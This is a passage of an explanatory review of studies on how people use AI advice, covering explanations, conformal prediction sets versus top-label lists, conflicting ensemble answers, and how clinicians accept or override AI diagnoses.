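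The experiment used only one question, with answers that GPT-3.5 generated in September 2023. A later paper, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), supports part of the result with an experiment in which 308 people used language models to answer factual questions. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, but people relied less on wrong answers when the explanations were inconsistent. These inconsistencies were within a single answer, so participants did not have to choose between models.

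### A merged answer and its parts

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), some participants saw only the AI's overall advice, which is close to a summary forecast, while others also saw the separate advice derived from each type of input. Participants followed correct advice or overrode wrong advice in 61.8% of trials with the overall advice alone and 63.1% with the separate advice added. Adding explanations as well raised this to 66.9%.

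Across all the displays, participants overrode the AI in 30.5% of trials. The AI was right in about two thirds of those cases, so people would have done 11 percentage points better by never overriding it. The richer displays led people to follow the advice more often but did not help them tell right advice from wrong. Showing the separate advice improved results by 1.3 points, much less than the 11 points lost by overriding the AI.

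### One label or a set of labels

An AI can also show uncertainty by listing several possible answers. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024), Cresswell, Sui and colleagues tested this with 600 people, 450 of them in the main experiment. Participants identified objects in photographs shown for about a fifth of a second, emotions in online comments, or the type of thing a name referred to. Some got no help, some saw the model's three most likely labels, and some saw a conformal set, which has more labels when the model is less certain.

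The researchers matched the conformal sets and the three-label lists so that both contained the right answer about equally often. On all three tasks, people were more accurate with conformal sets than with three labels or no help. The conformal sets were also shorter, averaging between 1.7 and 2.5 labels. They had no consistent effect on speed, although people identified names significantly faster with them.

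These results support varying the length of a list, but not necessarily showing alternatives, because no group saw only the model's top label and conformal sets helped most when they contained just one label. People also tended to do worse with the model's help than the model did alone. On emotions, they were right 59% of the time with conformal sets, while the model's top label was right 67% of the time. Participants saw the right answer after every response, so they could learn how far to trust the sets, which a doctor often can't do.

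*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (2024) compares showing people one predicted label with showing them several. Its 600 participants each labelled 16 images, choosing from 1,000 possible labels. They saw no prediction, one label, the ten most likely labels or a conformal prediction set. Overall accuracy was 41% without help, 63% with one label, 64% with ten and 66% with a conformal set. People took about 20 minutes on average, and slightly longer with ten labels or a conformal set.

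The small overall differences hide large ones that point in opposite directions. The researchers distorted some images, for example by adding blur or snow, and also sorted them by how hard they were for the model:

| Images | Top label right | Average set size | Accuracy with one label | With ten labels | With a set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted, easy | 100% | 17 | 90% | 86% | 80% |
| Undistorted, hard, smaller sets | 40% | 8 | 56% | 65% | 74% |
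| Distorted, hard, smaller sets | 0% | 30 | 17% | 36% | 45% |
| Distorted, hard, larger sets | 10% | 91 | 41% | 30% | 51% |

Showing more labels led more people to reject the model's top label on the easy distorted images, where that label was always right. People did better with a set of labels on the hard images, where the top label was usually wrong. A single wrong label could be worse than no help. On the two groups of hard distorted images, people who saw one label scored 17% and 41%, while people who saw no predictions scored 24% and 52%.

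The sets' advantage on distorted images may be smaller in practice. The sets contained the right label for 90% of the chosen hard images, but tended to contain it for about 80% in other selections of distorted images. The one-label and ten-label displays also showed the model's probabilities, which the sets did not, so the displays differed in more than list length.

A list can also discourage people from considering answers that aren't on it. On undistorted images, 90% of people shown sets and 95% of those shown ten labels took every answer from the display, compared with 39% of those shown one label. If a hospital's display listed only "benign" and "cancer" for the scan, a doctor might be less likely to consider infection.

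Even when a list of possible answers (a prediction set) includes the right one, the reader still has to choose. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that nobody has fully defined the best way to use a prediction set. A doctor shown "benign or cancer" cannot tell from that alone whether the chance of cancer is 10% or 60%, and the decision to order a test may depend on it.

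### Checking, distrust or finding an ally

Lower trust is the best-supported explanation, because people who saw conflicting advice repeatedly followed both correct and incorrect advice less often. Lower trust helps when the advice is poor and hurts when it is good, so the same display can improve decisions with one ensemble and worsen them with another.

Most of the evidence that people check conflicting answers comes from their own accounts. One participant in Lee and colleagues' study said the differences "forced me to stop and consider the information". In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust, Reliability* (2025), people who saw several responses at once compared them for consistency. This had no significant effect on how they perceived the system, and some welcomed disagreement, especially on questions that asked for advice. But comparing answers is a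 weak check because language models share many mistakes.

People also seem to look for a model that agrees with them. Some of Lee and colleagues' participants chose the passage that fitted what they already knew, and one was reassured when one of two conflicting answers matched their own. Clinicians do something similar with a single system. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, their most common form of agreement with AI information was to treat it as confirmation of a plan they already had. An ensemble makes such confirmation easier to find, because only one model has to agree.

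The experiments with second opinions and decision trees don't show whether participants kept their first answer because an adviser supported it or because they trusted the advisers less. Their questions had two possible answers, so whenever the advisers disagreed, at least one of them supported the participant's first answer. With three possible answers, advisers could disagree without any of them supporting it. If a doctor first suspected infection and stuck with it even though it wasn't among the models' top classes for the scan, distrust would be the more likely reason.

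### What is known about clinicians

Most studies of clinicians test advice from one AI system. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* shows how often clinicians can be wrong when they reject that advice. In that study, the clinicians' first diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499 of 1,300 assessments. They accepted the AI's diagnosis in 79% of those cases, and were right 96% of the time when they accepted it but only 32% of the time when they rejected it. Professors rejected it more often than junior doctors, and were right in 42% of the cases where they did so. When a model is this accurate, a display that makes doctors more sceptical of it could easily lead them to make more mistakes.

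Experience may protect clinicians against bad advice. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* tested 20 radiology residents on 15 invented cases. The residents recommended the right management 84% of the time when the AI's estimate was concordant and 67% when it was discordant. Accuracy hardly changed among advanced residents (91% and 89%), so nearly all of the drop came from less experienced residents.

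In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, lists of possible diagnoses from language models helped less experienced physicians make better diagnoses but did not help specialists. Biased responses from the models markedly reduced this benefit.

Doctors sometimes choose a diagnosis other than the first one an AI lists. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine*, a review, describes 102,059 virtual visits in which clinicians chose the AI's top diagnosis 61% of the time and another diagnosis from its list 23% of the time. The clinicians saw the list before deciding, so these figures measure agreement with the AI and can't show whether the list made them more accurate.

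None of these experiments showed people a table of several models' probabilities for every class, like the one for the scan, and no study with clinicians appears to have done so. The experiments also didn't measure how accurately people decide when they see answers from several current language models side by side. The evidence for a full display of classifications is therefore indirect. A prediction set lists the possible classes without showing which models support each one. Side-by-side answers show which models disagree, but usually not how strongly. It is still unknown whether the extra detail in a full table would help doctors tell which models to believe.
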